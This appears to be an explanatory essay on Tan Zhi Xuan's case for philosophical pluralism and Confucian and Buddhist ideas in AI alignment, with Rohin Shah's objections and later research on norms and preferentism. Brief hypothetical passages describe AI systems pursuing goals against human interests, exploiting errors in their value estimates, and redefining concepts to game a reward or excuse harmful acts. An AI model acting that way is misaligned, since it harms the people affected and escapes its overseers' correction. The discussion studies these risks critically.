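# Tan Zhi Xuan on philosophical pluralism and non-Western philosophy in AI alignment

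## The 2020 talk and its case for philosophical pluralism

AI alignment aims to make AI systems act reliably in line with human values or interests. Most of the work is technical, but it depends on answers to much older questions, such as what a value is and what it means to act rationally. In a 2020 talk, Tan Zhi Xuan, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued that alignment researchers had drawn their answers from too few philosophical traditions, and that others, including Confucian and Buddhist thought, could help with some of the field's open problems.

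Xuan (Tan is the surname) made the case for philosophical pluralism in a 2020 talk at EAGxAsiaPacific, a regional conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. In the abstract, Xuan traced AI alignment's narrow set of perspectives to that movement and to computer science. An extended transcript followed on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers discuss their work, and some of the best criticism of the talk is in the comments there. The talk's background included Xuan's research at MIT, where they wrote programs that infer people's goals from their actions, advised by Vikash Mansinghka and the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum. Since August 2025, Xuan has been a professor at the National University of Singapore (NUS), where they run a lab on cooperative AI.

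### Why a wish is hard to specify

Engineers need to express a computer's goal in a form it can work with, and AI researchers have borrowed much of that form from economics. A preference ranks one option above another, such as tea over coffee, without giving a reason. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. According to expected utility theory, a rational agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest sum. Suppose a walk without an umbrella is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, while a walk with an umbrella is worth 8 either way. With a 30 per cent chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home scores 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is less than 8, so a rational walker takes the umbrella. A reward function does a related job in a learning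 system. It scores each step an agent takes, and reinforcement learning adjusts the agent to raise the total.

Xuan introduced the difficulty of determining what people want with an invented dialogue between a person and a superintelligent chatbot named GPT-5 (OpenAI released a real model of that name five years later). The person asks for everyone on the planet to be happy, and the chatbot proposes to put them all in stasis and inject them with heroin. The person objects that not everyone wants heroin and tells it to satisfy people's preferences instead. When the chatbot asks how to find those preferences, the person suggests listening to what people say or watching what they do. The chatbot responds with the example of someone who cannot bear to hurt animals but keeps eating meat. The person then suggests doing what people would want if they could think longer or had more willpower. The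 chatbot reckons that the meat-eater would then come to support human extinction to save other species. When the person tells it to stop, it asks how it can know whether that is what the person really wants.

Philosophers have seriously defended versions of each formula: that a good life consists in pleasure, in getting what one wants, or in getting what one would want after ideal reflection. The dialogue covers much of the modern debate about well-being in under a minute. It also assumes a machine that accepts each formula literally and pursues it without limit, and the main objection to the talk starts from that assumption.

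Although philosophical puzzles like these are central to the field, Xuan found that it had a strong engineering bent. Overviews from 2016, 2018 and 2020 sorted the research under headings such as safe exploration, robustness and assurance. Xuan thought that jargon hid the philosophy underlying the research, and that researchers tended to turn ethical questions into questions about rewards and utility functions "a little too quickly". The field also had little overlap with related fields such as cognitive science, AI ethics and academic philosophy.

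### Five tendencies

Xuan described five leanings in the field's work and set each against an alternative that it crowds out.

Connectionism is the view that knowledge belongs in the numerical weights of a neural network rather than in the language-like statements and rules of the symbolic tradition in AI. Xuan uses "behaviourism" for a related assumption, that researchers can model or imitate people as agents that learn from enormous amounts of data and don't reason or plan. Cognitivists hold that an intelligent system needs abstract models of the world that it can reason with.

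The third tendency concerns motivation. On a Humean view, named after the philosopher David Hume, desires or "passions" move people to act, and a reward signal is a natural stand-in for a desire. A Kantian view allows that people also act on commitments, intentions and moral principles. For example, someone might help a friend move house because they promised to, long after they stopped wanting to help. A Kantian can easily explain this as acting on a commitment, but it is slightly awkward for a Humean, who has to find a further desire, perhaps the desire to keep promises.

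Fourth, the field treats rationality as a matter of decision theory, in which a rational agent updates its probabilities correctly and then maximises expected value. Xuan pointed out that philosophers have historically meant much more by the word, including logic, argument, and the question of what it makes sense to value. Fifth, the field tends towards a broad form of consequentialism, on which ethics comes down to how good or bad the resulting state of the world is. This leaves out theories based on duties, attitudes such as respect, or principles that people could agree on.

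Xuan attributed the first three of these five views to the recent success of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. Before that, much of AI research favored logic and explicit planning. The last two came from the field's founders, many of whom belonged to the effective altruism and rationalist communities or had trained in economics and computer science. University researchers had long avoided alignment, so there were few outsiders to question the founders' views.

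Xuan acknowledged that the survey was subjective. It drew on work highlighted in the Alignment Newsletter and on discussions at the Alignment Forum. Rohin Shah, the alignment researcher who wrote the newsletter, replied that its highlights reflected his limits and his judgement of what mattered, so they would make the field look more parochial than it was. Shah added that someone who started from the interests of Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, would get a very different picture. Xuan agreed, and wished that more newcomers knew the work of Russell's research centre.

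Shah also disputed the fifth tendency. He wrote that alignment researchers may be consequentialists but their tools are not consequentialist, since a reward function can score actions, or a whole history of actions, and so can express almost any ethical view. Xuan agreed that reward functions can express these views but doubted that this mattered much, because a system may be unable to learn what its formalism can in principle express. For example, Xuan thought a deep reinforcement learning agent was unlikely to learn the concept of a promise in a form that carries over to new situations, unless its designers built in some bias towards logical structure. Xuan added that people who describe all motivation as reward tend to overlook how human goals are structured, with smaller aims serving larger plans and reasons that people can give for each.

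Explaining where a view came from does not show that it is wrong. Xuan concluded, with suitable modesty, that very smart people had thought hard about these matters but that their surroundings could still have systematically biased them. That is a reason to search more widely, though it does not establish whether the search would find anything better.

### Four reasons for pluralism

Xuan uses "philosophical pluralism" to mean serious engagement with several philosophical traditions and disciplines, plus openness to the possibility that the AI alignment problem has several good answers. Xuan gave four reasons for it, which support rather different conclusions.

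The first reason is the streetlight fallacy, named after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. If researchers only explore the philosophy familiar to Western-educated elites, they will probably miss ideas that matter. Xuan cited the philosopher Jay Garfield, who argues that Western philosophers should not ignore Buddhist ones because the two share so many concerns. Taken alone, this reason would justify a longer reading list and some research funding. It is compatible with there being one correct answer, and it would no longer hold if the wider search kept finding nothing. One commenter on the transcript expected the search to fail, arguing that alignment needs such specific solutions that nobody will find them in a literature written by people who had never encountered the problem. The commenter thought Anglo-American philosophy does no better here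 than Buddhist philosophy.

Moral uncertainty is a second reason for pluralism. A researcher who is unsure what is right and thinks other traditions may have good answers has reason to spread effort across them, much as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy divides its money among several worldviews. How much effort each tradition deserves depends on how plausible the researcher already finds it. A committed utilitarian who gives Confucian ethics a one per cent chance of being right would need to devote very little effort to it, so the argument is a weak remedy for the narrowness Xuan criticized.

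Xuan also made a pragmatic political case for pluralism. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, had asked whether people who disagree about morality could still find a fair way to choose principles for AI. Drawing on this, Xuan argued that without pluralism, the various political actors would not cooperate. On its own, this supports compromise only among those whose cooperation matters, which would include China's government but probably not a small Jain community, however good its ideas.

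The last reason, which Xuan found the most compelling, is respect for people as equals who may choose their own values and ideals. Xuan drew on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* that people can rationally adopt many different worthwhile ideals, and that nobody has good reason to rank all legitimate ways of life on one universal scale. If so, different people's values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. This reason would apply even without moral uncertainty, so a developer who was sure of their own ethics would still have to build systems that leave room for other people's.

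The argument from respect for persons has gaps too. It can guide how a developer treats a Buddhist user, but it gives no particular reason to study Buddhist metaphysics. Somebody also has to decide which ways of life count as legitimate, and some traditions contest the ideal of equal, autonomous persons. Another commenter wondered how much would change in practice, since most researchers in the area were already trying to learn individual people's preferences. That seems a decent way to respect people's differences unless the mathematics is biased against some kinds of value. Xuan came to think that it is, which led to the later critique of preferences.

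### Shah's objection

Shah thought most of this would be right if one picture of the alignment problem were correct, but he thought that picture was wrong. In the picture, which he admitted was a caricature, people build a superintelligent system that optimises something to the exclusion of everything else, so they must first define "the good" exactly right. Anyone who believes this should be very humble about the definition, which leads to pluralism.

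Shah himself expects people to give AI systems tasks such as investing a sum of money without too much risk, and later much larger ones, such as running a whole company. In his view, nobody has a good argument that systems working on that scale will stay within bounds or follow common sense, and some might pursue their goals against human interests, with extinction as the worst case. For Shah, alignment is mainly about removing that danger, which requires a general method of building systems that "pursue some specific task, interpreted the way we meant it". He leaves the choice of tasks to markets, regulators and public pressure. This approach avoids many of the philosophical difficulties because it doesn't require defining the good. Shah added that his might well be the minority view in the field.

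Xuan answered that the caricature did not fit their view. They did not think that powerful AI systems would necessarily optimise anything, and they thought developers should actively avoid building systems that optimise the whole world. They were worried about the concepts researchers use. A researcher who defines rationality as maximising expected future reward has already taken a position on what value and rationality are, usually without noticing, because the position is built into the mathematics. Shah's alternative had the same problem. Common sense includes social and moral sense, which are irreducibly normative because they concern what people ought to do as well as what they in fact do. Xuan thought the difficulty of building a machine that follows common sense was of the same order of magnitude as the difficulty of defining the good. The jobs such machines would do are also often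 open-ended. A personal assistant or a care robot cannot work from a narrow task description, so it must rely heavily on common sense.

Shah replied first that children learn common sense without any explicit theory of ethics, so a machine might do the same. Second, a good enough imitation of a human would need to have common sense in some implicit form, and GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, already showed traces of it. He thought the normativity of common sense meant only that aliens who had never met humans could not build a machine with human common sense, whereas humans can because they can observe the effects of their norms everywhere.

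A commenter objected that children learn right from wrong too, so if childhood learning is good enough for common sense, it should be good enough for ethics. Shah was willing to assume that AI would learn right from wrong about as well as children do. But he argued that a system that maximises its estimate of the good as hard as it can will seek out the places where the estimate is wrong, so the estimate has to be almost perfect. A rough estimate is enough if the system never optimises that hard. The commenter then asked what the common sense would govern. A machine told to build the best spaceship it can might build an ordinary one and stop, or it might turn the galaxy into spaceships by a series of individually sensible steps. Shah's argument depends on the machine stopping, and he conceded that "common sense" was a placeholder for something researchers still had to work out.

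Later evidence favours Shah on the narrower question of learning. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4.5 could predict the average American rating of 555 everyday scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church, on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Its predictions were closer to the average than the ratings of any of the 555 human participants. The comparison slightly favoured the model, because it was trying to predict the average while the participants gave their own opinions. The model also made some strange mistakes, such as predicting 2.73 for reading in church when the average was 6.43. Still, it had learned the norms from text without being given a theory of ethics.

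*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from four leading models with survey ratings of 150 scenarios in 90 societies. The models severely underestimated how much norms differ between cultures. For many scenarios they could barely tell which societies were more permissive, and their errors were somewhat smaller for more developed countries. Prompts in the local language helped only modestly. This is close to the parochialism that concerned Xuan, though it now affects what the models know as well as what researchers read. Both studies tested whether models know the norms, not whether they act on them, a distinction Shah had also drawn about GPT-3.

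Xuan and Shah ended up closer to agreement than they began. Neither wanted anyone to build a machine that maximises a single definition of the good, and Shah thought developers would avoid doing so by default. Shah accepted that any approach that locks in philosophical commitments should consider a plurality of them, and that this applies most to a plan to work out "human values" and have an AI maximise them. Xuan agreed that following common sense is a lower bar than solving moral philosophy. They still disagreed about how much philosophy a phrase like "the way we meant it" involves.

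### The bet on deep learning

The other long argument in the comments was over Xuan's view that the field had bet too heavily on deep learning. Xuan recalled earlier fashions, such as the expert systems of the 1980s. Xuan also cited a debate at a 2019 AI conference where most of the audience voted against a continued focus on machine learning, although most of the conference's papers were about it. Prominent researchers, including Russell, Gary Marcus and Xuan's adviser Tenenbaum, wanted a revival of symbolic and probabilistic methods, in which programmers write down an explicit model of some part of the world and the computer reasons over it. Xuan expected future advances to come from clever combinations of these methods with neural networks.

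Shah replied that the most successful method is the sensible default for anyone without strong evidence to the contrary. He thought a field should pursue many approaches if it had a million researchers but not if it had five, and that alignment was still closer to the smaller size. He said alignment researchers should work on whatever paradigm dominates and be ready to switch. He expected hybrid systems to be useful and saw no new alignment problems in them.

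In comments on a later talk, in 2022, Xuan still held to the bet, calling it a minority view in alignment but seeing "a clear path to scaling". Xuan favored it partly for safety, because people can read, check and edit a symbolic model, as they do with a game engine or an epidemic simulator. Xuan doubted that deep learning alone would produce anything both as useful and as legible.

The bet was wrong as a forecast about capabilities. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 have large, general-purpose neural networks at their core, and these improved faster than even sympathetic observers expected. Even the Safeguarded AI programme at the British research agency ARIA, which set out to pair AI with mathematical proof, dropped its plan to fund specialised AI systems for the purpose. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that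 general models were likely to gain most of the needed abilities soon anyway. ARIA kept the other half of the programme, a toolkit for writing and checking proofs, and widened it.

Marcus reads the record the other way in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026). He points to the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which has a 3,167-line component full of hand-written if-then rules, and concludes that the product works so well because it is a hybrid. The results in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, make that hard to believe. METR ran the same model once inside Claude Code and once inside a very simple loop, and compared the length of the tasks it could complete. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code came out ahead 50.7 per cent of the time, which is no better than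 chance. OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, beat METR's own software in only 14.5 per cent of samples. The simple loop is also conventional code, so METR did not test a network with no symbolic help. But Claude Code's elaborate wrapper added nothing measurable on these tasks, which the agents did without human supervision.

Symbolic methods still have some advantages in cost and legibility. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system with no neural network that solves 13.33 per cent of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, for a small fraction of a cent per task and with reasoning that a person can read. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, and they forecast hybrids of the kind Xuan builds. According to NUS Computing's *From Frustrated Commands to Cooperative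 Partners* (2025), one of Xuan's programs, which combines a small language model with an explicit model of how people plan, inferred people's goals with nearly 97 per cent accuracy and clearly beat GPT-4V. However, GPT-4V dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence of how the program would compare with current models.

Shah's advice that alignment researchers follow the dominant paradigm has therefore held up well. This counts against Xuan on connectionism and, to some extent, on behaviourism. The damage is limited, though, because developers can build a highly capable neural network and still be wrong about what a value is.

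## What Confucian and Buddhist philosophy are meant to add

Xuan gave three examples of open problems in AI alignment where non-Western philosophy might help: how a machine should learn social norms, what should happen to its goals when its picture of the world changes, and how it should understand attitudes such as love or boredom. Xuan drew the examples from the limited Chinese and Buddhist philosophy they knew, and did not offer them as a survey.

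### Norms before preferences

An AI system that works among people has to follow many unwritten rules. Game theorists' standard account is that people start with preferences and such norms grow out of them. For example, each driver prefers to drive on whichever side the other drivers use, so a country settles on one side, and the rule is valuable because it prevents crashes.

Xuan found a different view in Confucian ethics, which gives an important role to li (禮), or ritual propriety. Li covers sacrifices and funerals but also everyday manners. In the *Analects*, the collection of sayings attributed to him, Confucius tells a student that people become humane by restraining themselves and returning to li. To explain why a good person would need ceremonies, Xuan drew on the philosopher Kwong-loi Shun, who argues that ritual forms may be mere conventions, but without them people could not express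 attitudes such as respect or reverence, or make them intelligible to each other. For example, a bow shows respect only among people who understand it that way.

Elizabeth Anderson, whose work informed Xuan's favourite argument for pluralism, holds a similar view. She argues that people can value something in a particular way only in a society with norms for doing so. For example, nobody can honour a guest where no word or gesture counts as honouring. Xuan grew up finding much Confucian thought pointless and oppressive, and came to accept this part of it partly through reading Anderson. If Anderson and the Confucians are right, many norms shape what individuals value, and game theorists have the order backwards for those norms.

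Hardly anyone disputes that people absorb preferences from their surroundings, and a game theorist can add that to the model. The point about expression goes further, since it implies that some attitudes could not exist in their present form without shared conventions. But it doesn't follow that norms are valuable in themselves, as the Confucian view holds in Xuan's presentation. People need a language to make promises, but nobody concludes from this that English grammar is valuable in itself. A Confucian could reply that a respectful act is valuable in itself and that its form is part of the act. That is plausible for funeral rites but not for norms like which side of the road to drive on.

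Specialists disagree about li as well. Herbert Fingarette, in *Confucius* (1972), came close to identifying humaneness with the skilled performance of li, while other scholars treat li as a means of cultivating a separate humaneness. In *Jen and Li in the Analects* (1993), Shun argued for a position between these, comparing li to a linguistic practice. Within one community, having a concept largely means being able to use the words for it, but another community can have the same concept in other words. Speakers can also have good reasons to change their words, as Confucius does for li in the *Analects* when he accepts a silk ceremonial cap in place of the traditional linen one because it is more frugal. He refuses, however, to follow the new fashion of bowing at the top of the steps, which he finds arrogant.

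Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, explained ritual in a way that a game theorist would recognise. He argued that because goods are scarce, unlimited desire leads to conflict, and that the ancient kings established ritual to set limits. He also thought that ritual gives a proper form to feelings such as grief. A contrast between instrumental Western norms and intrinsic Confucian ones is therefore too simple, and Xuan knew this. When Rohin Shah summarised the talk for his newsletter, Xuan asked him to write "certain interpretations of Confucian philosophy" to avoid suggesting that the tradition was monolithic.

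In practice, this would change what an AI system learns. A common approach is to infer each person's preferences from their behaviour and then balance them across society. Xuan suggested modelling how people take in norms, including through observation, instruction, ritual practice and punishment. Suppose a system observes a woman wearing black to three funerals. If it only records preferences, it may conclude that she likes black, or at best that she likes black at funerals. If it has learned that mourners wear whatever their community treats as mourning dress, it needs less data to predict that she would wear white at a funeral in a community where white is the custom.

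Xuan made a stronger proposal for concepts such as beautiful, racist, admirable and just. The system should defer to the outcome of a social process in which people start from existing standards, examine the particular case, and weigh reasons for applying or revising the standards, rather than to any individual's preferences, even after careful reflection. For example, an advertiser's sincere opinion that a poster is not racist doesn't settle whether it is. One commenter compared the proposal with computational social choice, the study of rules for combining many people's preferences into one decision, and noted that Xuan seemed to want to start from community norms instead of individual preferences.

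The same commenter doubted that all social norms have value, and Xuan had already acknowledged in the talk that some are oppressive. This is a serious problem for a machine that learns norms by modelling how people absorb them. People absorb some norms through punishment, so the machine will learn norms that survive only because people are afraid to break them. Allowing norms to be revised helps if everyone has a say, but the people whom a norm harms most are often those with the least say. Their private wishes may then be the best evidence that something is wrong with the norm. A system built on norms would still need to learn individual preferences, at least to find out which norms people want to drop.

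### Goals that lose their meaning

An agent's goal depends on how the agent represents the world, so the goal can lose its clear meaning when the agent adopts a better representation. Peter de Blanc raised this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment research group.

Suppose a program is meant to save as many fish species as possible, and can protect either a river with three species or a bay with one. It chooses the river. Then genetic data show that the fish in the bay belong to four lineages that look alike but don't interbreed. If each lineage counts as a species, protecting the bay would save four species instead of three. The instructions no longer settle what the program should do, even though nobody has changed them and the program has made no mistake. Whoever wrote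 "species" had not thought about lineages.

De Blanc considered translating the goal mechanically, by matching each state in the new model with the old states that behave most like it and carrying over their utilities. This treats the shift as something that happens to the agent, which then has to preserve its goal. Xuan thought Buddhist philosophy suggested a different approach, in which the agent chooses its representation with a purpose in mind.

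The idea comes from Madhyamaka, a school that goes back to Nāgārjuna, an Indian philosopher who lived around the second century. Most people grow up believing that the world is just as it appears, and after learning some science they may decide that their minds represent a real world more or less accurately. On Xuan's account, Madhyamaka philosophers go further and deny that anything is ultimately real or true. All facts are true at best by convention, and even if a world exists independently of the mind, no single representation of it is the correct one. Some representations are still better than others for relieving suffering, and part of Buddhist practice is moving to those.

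Xuan illustrated this with the *Vimalakīrti Sutra*, a text about 1,800 years old. In a scene about gender, the monk Śāriputra asks a goddess why she doesn't change out of her female form. She answers that she has looked for her femaleness for twelve years without finding it. Then she swaps their bodies and asks him why he doesn't change out of his. Xuan saw a parallel with conceptual engineering, in which recent analytic philosophers redesign concepts to serve a purpose. For example, Sally Haslanger, a philosopher at MIT, defines a woman roughly as someone whom society subordinates because of bodily features that people take as signs of a female role in reproduction. She chose this definition because it is useful for fighting injustice. The parallel is only partial, because the goddess shows Śāriputra that nothing fixed underlies his concept but doesn't give him a new one, whereas Haslanger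 provides the kind of replacement a machine would need.

For the fish, Xuan's approach would have the program choose how to count species based on the purpose of the count. If the aim was to preserve genetic variety, it should count lineages. If the aim was to keep the food web working, the four lineages in the bay may all play the same role and count as one. The program would then reconsider its aims in light of the new categories, and might change the categories again. Xuan acknowledged that nobody had a theory of when to make such shifts or how to revise the aims afterwards, but pointed to partial progress such as MIRI's work on formalising how an agent divides the world into "self" and "other". In a later comment, Xuan cited "a very small step" on the related problem of a person and a robot having different models of the world. This was a program by Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey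 Levine that explains someone's odd actions by inferring their mistaken beliefs about how things work, which they had tested in simulation and with 12 participants.

Scholars of Madhyamaka would question parts of Xuan's account. Mark Siderits interprets the doctrine much as Xuan does, as the claim that the ultimate truth is that there is no ultimate truth. Others think Nāgārjuna accepted an ultimate reality that words and concepts cannot capture. A dispute about conventional truth matters more here. Many interpreters read Candrakīrti, a seventh-century commentator, as holding that conventional truth is whatever ordinary people accept. Tom Tillemans, in a chapter of *Moonshadows* (2011), worries that this leads to a dismal relativism, in which nobody could say that a new convention improves on an old one. Xuan's proposal depends on such judgments. Later Madhyamaka writers such as Śāntarakṣita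 and Kamalaśīla offer more help, because they tied conventional reality to what things can do. On their view, a person who takes a mirage for water is wrong even about conventional reality, since nobody can drink a mirage.

One commenter was at first horrified by the proposal, because an AI might do something terrible and then change its concepts so that the act no longer counted as terrible. If the fish program gets credit for each species saved, for example, it can raise its score without saving more fish by adopting the finest classification available. The commenter wanted such a system to keep some fixed "tethers" and to treat a few concepts as real, such as its impact on the world and its corrigibility (letting people correct it). That would limit the damage, but a changed world model can blur those concepts too. For example, if a system runs as thousands of copies, it isn't clear which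 of them people have to be able to switch off. It would be safer to require human approval for any change of concept that affects a goal. Nāgārjuna himself warned that emptiness, his term for the lack of any fixed nature in things, destroys those who misunderstand it, like a snake grasped the wrong way.

The commenter who had expected a wider search of the literature to fail gave the sutra as a typical example. A modern reader with plenty of hindsight can find such a passage interesting, but designing a goal system that copes with ontological shifts takes far more precision. The commenter called for "bespoke" philosophy aimed at the technical problem, which would probably sound more like analytic philosophy than like continental or Vedic thought. People with different mental tools could still contribute, and the commenter was more excited about living students of the world's philosophies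 than about the literature. The commenter seems largely right. Xuan took from Madhyamaka the useful question of what a given concept is for, but a reader of Haslanger could have reached it without the sutra, and the answer for any particular machine has to come from somewhere else.

Shah had never been convinced that ontological shifts deserved special worry, except as one way a system could fail in unfamiliar conditions. When someone replied that the whole alignment problem could be seen as one of ontological shifts, Shah agreed that many problems could be described that way but suspected that other framings would lead to more solutions.

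### What reward leaves out

Xuan's last example was about feelings rather than concepts. A preference is a thin attitude that only ranks options. People also respect, admire and love things, or find them shocking or boring, and these thick attitudes call for different treatment. Someone who loves a friend doesn't want a more amusing replacement, and someone who respects a colleague will let her make her own decision, even a slightly worse one. A system that records both the friend and the colleague as a score of 5 loses the information it needs to treat either of them well. Xuan thought alignment researchers were reducing all such attitudes to "reward", and considered this very dangerous. Work on emotion recognition was not much better, because it typically sorted feelings into six fixed categories. Xuan would have preferred researchers to speak of "reasons for action" and "motivational states".

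Xuan recommended neurophenomenology, a field that combines careful first-person reports of experience with brain measurements. It draws on Buddhist, Jain and Vedic practice, whose practitioners have long studied what desire is and which mental factors lead to suffering. Xuan did not think alignment would require this much detail, since people help each other without fully understanding each other's minds. But a machine would probably need the ordinary understanding that people have different experiences and care about them in different ways, and Xuan thought AI was very far from having it.

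Shah replied that knowledge of what people want doesn't have to come from a reward function. A language model such as GPT-3 learns this from text during its initial training, and can form whatever concepts represent it best. Reward is then used only to encourage certain kinds of output. This answers much of Xuan's complaint about what a machine can represent, because language models are trained on many descriptions of love and boredom and are not limited to six categories.

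The complaint applies better to the training that follows, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the higher ratings. A later comment in *All of xuan's Comments + Replies* suggested that this method draws out a single scale of goodness, whereas people judge things by many different kinds of goodness. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, agreed that a model without this training in a sense reflects a variety of human goals, but thought this a poor way to reflect them because the model in effect picks a goal at random. He preferred choosing a goal deliberately or combining several, and expressing the result as a reward.

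Xuan ended with a question from Buddhist philosophy about how anyone can act effectively without desire or suffering. The question could matter for AI, though each step of the reasoning is uncertain. Consciousness may have evolved because it does something useful. If so, an AI may need consciousness to be as useful as a human, and a conscious AI may suffer. AI systems have since become useful for much skilled work, so either that work doesn't require consciousness or some of these systems are already conscious. Nobody has a test that would settle which.

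Agarwal and Edelman, in *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (2020), looked for a design that would keep the benefits of consciousness. They drew on the Buddhist idea that suffering comes from identifying with a self. In their account, a conscious system has a model of itself and suffers when it takes itself to be the thing in the model. A system that could represent damage or failure without that identification would still learn from them without suffering. Xuan called the paper a valiant attempt to say in computational terms what suffering might be, but found its definition of suffering imprecise and probably contentious, and noticed that it makes one particular solution available.

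That doubt is serious. If suffering requires identification with a self, then removing the identification removes the suffering by definition, whatever the system's states are like. It would also follow that an animal too simple to have a model of itself cannot suffer, which many people would reject. Śāntideva, an eighth-century Buddhist monk, gave an argument that points the other way. He held that because there is no real self, suffering has no owner, and that people should prevent it simply because it is suffering. If an unpleasant state remained in the machine after the identification had gone, by his argument it would still matter.

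The doctrine that there is no lasting self has other consequences for AI. Ziesche (2023), in *Stimuli from selected non-Western approaches to AI ethics*, reports an argument that concerns about privacy are misplaced if there is no personal identity to protect. Ziesche proposes that AI systems should protect the privacy of those who want it, without settling whether a lasting self exists. This is sensible, but it makes no use of the doctrine.

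### A later test of Buddhist principles

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), a group that includes neuroscientists and a scholar of religion at Princeton, took the general idea much further in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*. They propose building four principles into an AI system's model of the world instead of imposing rules from outside. Mindfulness means that the system monitors its own processes and notices new subgoals as they emerge. Emptiness, which they trace to Nāgārjuna, means treating every concept, goal and value as approximate and dependent on context. Non-duality means loosening the boundary between self and other, and boundless care means unconditional concern for the flourishing of all beings.

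For future systems they favour active inference, a framework from neuroscience in which an agent perceives and acts to reduce the gap between what it predicts and what it senses, though they accept that a full move to such designs may be premature. For current models they suggest writing the principles into a constitution, a set of guidelines that a model uses to criticise its own answers, or rewarding the model for reasoning in line with them.

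Their experiment, which they describe as a pilot, was much more modest. They prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to reflect on the principles and tested it on AILuminate, a benchmark of how safely models respond to hazardous requests. The prompts improved its performance, particularly those that combined the principles.

This is weak support for the larger proposal. A prompt changes a model's instructions, not its architecture or training, so the result is little evidence of how a system with the principles built in would behave. A request to think carefully about ethics might also help whatever tradition it came from. Showing that the Buddhist content mattered would require a comparison with equally detailed prompts based on, say, Kant or a hospital's code of conduct. The benchmark also has little to do with ontological shifts, because a model can answer a dangerous question safely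 without having to decide what its goals mean when its understanding of the world changes.

The principles are also in tension with each other. Laukkonen and colleagues want emptiness to stop an AI from clinging dogmatically to a goal, and they think it should hold its values loosely too, but they want its care for all beings to be unconditional. A system that applied emptiness consistently would have to treat that care as one more approximate, context-dependent value. They also expect a system that understands how beings depend on each other to care about their well-being as continuous with its own, but a skilled manipulator may understand this dependence very well without such care.

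## Xuan's critique of preferences and utility

The complaint about reward in Xuan's talk grew into a much longer argument in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Xuan wrote with Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton for the journal *Philosophical Studies*. The paper is about preferentism, a cluster of views that treats preferences as the basis of human values, of rationality and of alignment. It divides the cluster into four theses:

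1. People approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. A rational agent maximises expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system aligned with one person acts to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
4. An AI system aligned with many people does the same for their combined preferences.

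Few researchers would accept all four theses, but Xuan and colleagues think that most approaches to alignment assume at least two. Their critique covers many topics briefly, and they don't claim to refute any one thesis decisively. The fourth thesis raises its own political questions, but it also depends on the others, because nobody can add up everyone's preferences if numbers cannot represent one person's.

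### How common preferentism is

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), a group led from Google, tried to measure how far the field relies on preferences. They started with four influential papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept 94 that dealt with value alignment in some depth. Two members read each paper and answered a set of questions about it. Of the 94 papers, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87 per cent used utility maximisation, openly or implicitly. In 79 per cent, the researchers never defined or described what they meant by values.

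The sample makes high figures likely, because all four starting papers are about training AI systems on human preferences and papers that cite them will tend to use preferences too. The group also took Xuan's critique as one of its starting points and knew what it was looking for. Its readers agreed about preferences 85.5 per cent of the time, but when nearly every paper gets the same answer, readers often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.37 on that question and 0.25 on whether a paper defined values. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before they draw even tentative conclusions. The general picture is probably right for this part of the field, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

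Some of these papers may also be less preferentist than they sound. Xuan and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train a chatbot on people's ratings, raters typically judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would like it themselves. The developers call these judgements preferences but use them as evidence of a standard.

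### Preferences as a model of people

To learn what people want from what they do, a program needs a rule that connects the two. Nobody always picks the best option, so researchers commonly use a rule called Boltzmann rationality, after a formula in physics:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

The probability that a person makes choice c rises exponentially with its expected utility, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose tea is worth 2 to someone and coffee is worth 1. With β = 0 they choose at random, with β = 1 they choose tea 73 per cent of the time, and with β = 3 about 95 per cent. Given a person's observed choices, the program looks for utilities that would make those choices likely. RLHF applies the same rule to a rater's choice between two answers.

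The rule treats every mistake as random noise, but people also make systematic mistakes. Suppose a shopper always pays $40 for a warranty against a $500 repair. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of needing the repair, which would make the warranty worth $50. The real chance is 2 per cent, so it is worth $10. A program that uses the real odds to interpret her consistent purchases will infer that she is unusually averse to repair bills.

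Programmers could give the program a list of known biases, but psychologists may not have found them all. Programmers could instead let the program learn the biases along with the preferences, but the same behaviour could come from someone who pursues a goal competently or someone who wants the opposite and always fails. Xuan and colleagues propose assuming that people are resource-rational, meaning that they make sensible use of limited time and attention. On this assumption, a chess player who walks into a trap probably wanted to win and didn't look far enough ahead.

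That still leaves the question of what the program should be trying to recover. In reinforcement learning it is usually a reward function, and the value of a course of events is its total reward:

U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …

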